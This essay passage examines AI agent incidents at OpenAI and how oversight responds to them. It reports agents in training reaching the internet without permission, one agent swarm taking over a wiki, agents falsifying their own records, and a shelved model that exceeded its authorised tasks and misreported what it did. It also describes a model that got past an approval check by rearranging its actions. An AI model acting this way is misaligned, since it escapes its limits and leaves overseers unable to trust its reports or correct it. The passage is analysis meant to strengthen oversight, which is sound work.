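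OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

The investigators also struggled to review all the material. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and say they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated had also falsified parts of their own records, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the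 report. METR says it found no important removals beyond those it marks.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI changed its rules for judging alarms as well as its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's aim to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue after an alert. The new rule makes stopping the default, which matters most when the evidence is unclear.

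Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent that takes 10 actions a minute can take 600 before the pause. Monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing as the models use for the work being monitored. While strengthening its safeguards, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run of that type.

The next incident under the new arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was well within its target, but at 10 actions a minute, the agent would have taken 150 actions before the alert and around 1,500 more before the stop. OpenAI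 then stopped training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster to a similar problem. OpenAI reports that during tests of one of its models, the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within roughly an hour. That hour covers only judging and intervening, so a comparison with the other incidents would also require knowing how long the activity had gone on before anyone detected it.

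In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. The model had improved in some respects, including giving up less often when work got difficult. Mint describes a choice between making it more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

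The inaccurate reports are particularly bad for oversight, because a busy reviewer who can't read 1,500 actions will read the model's summary instead. The review worked here, since people tested a particular version and decided not to release it. But OpenAI's agents caused the earlier incidents before the agents were released, so a decision about release comes too late to prevent some of the risk.

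How well outsiders can judge these systems depends on what companies disclose. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in an earlier incident, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least check the findings.

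### What people can undo

When a user stops a system late, the damage depends on what the system has already done. If all 600 actions were edits to a draft, the user can throw the draft away.

| Step | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of an email | Delete it | Nothing |
| Change on a separate branch of the code | Delete the branch | Nothing |
| Change merged into the product | Reverse it | Harm to users in the meantime |
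| Deletion of a file that has a backup | Restore it | Loss of work since the backup |
| Deletion of the only copy | Nobody can | The whole loss |
| Sent message | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did |

The long-running model's public post belongs in the last row. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other entrants had already read it, and no backup of OpenAI's own systems could have reversed that. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite the post, including one from a test of another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

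Engineers can sometimes delay the point at which a system's action becomes permanent. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. This gives people more time to review what the system has done, without having to predict what it will do. It works only if they check within the ten minutes or the 30 days.

For steps that stay irreversible, the system can wait for a person's approval. In the argument about tool AI, reviewing all 200 steps of the program at 30 seconds each added 100 minutes. If only four steps are irreversible, reviewing those adds two minutes, provided a reviewer is immediately available. If the reviewer takes 20 minutes to respond each time, four separate requests add 82 minutes. A system that can prepare all four steps and submit them together adds only 22 minutes, and it may be able to continue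 reversible work while it waits.

Approval is worth having if

chance of a mistake × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of the approval

Suppose an agent writes to customers, one message in 500 contains a serious mistake that would cost the firm £5,000, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of such mistakes. Approval then saves an average of £8 a message, so it is worthwhile if reading and waiting cost £3. If the mistakes were instead in drafts and cost £10 each to fix, approval would save less than 2p a draft. If the reviewer starts approving messages without reading them, approval saves nothing and still delays every message. The rise in unread or barely read code at the company in He's study suggests that this can happen as volume grows, though the data can't show how carefully anyone read.

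An approval check also has to be triggered by the step it is meant to catch. OpenAI's long-running model got past one check by rearranging what it was doing, and a model that misreports its actions can't be relied on to identify which of them are irreversible. It is safer to have the mail server, for example, block any message that a person hasn't approved, however the model describes it.

Pausing a system is usually reversible. If a false alarm stops a coding agent for half an hour, the firm loses half an hour of the agent's work, but it may lose much more if it lets the agent continue while somebody checks a real alarm. That is a good argument for pausing automatically and checking the alarm afterwards, and OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The argument doesn't apply to an aircraft in flight or a crane with a load in the air, which need something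 safe to switch to, such as a backup controller.
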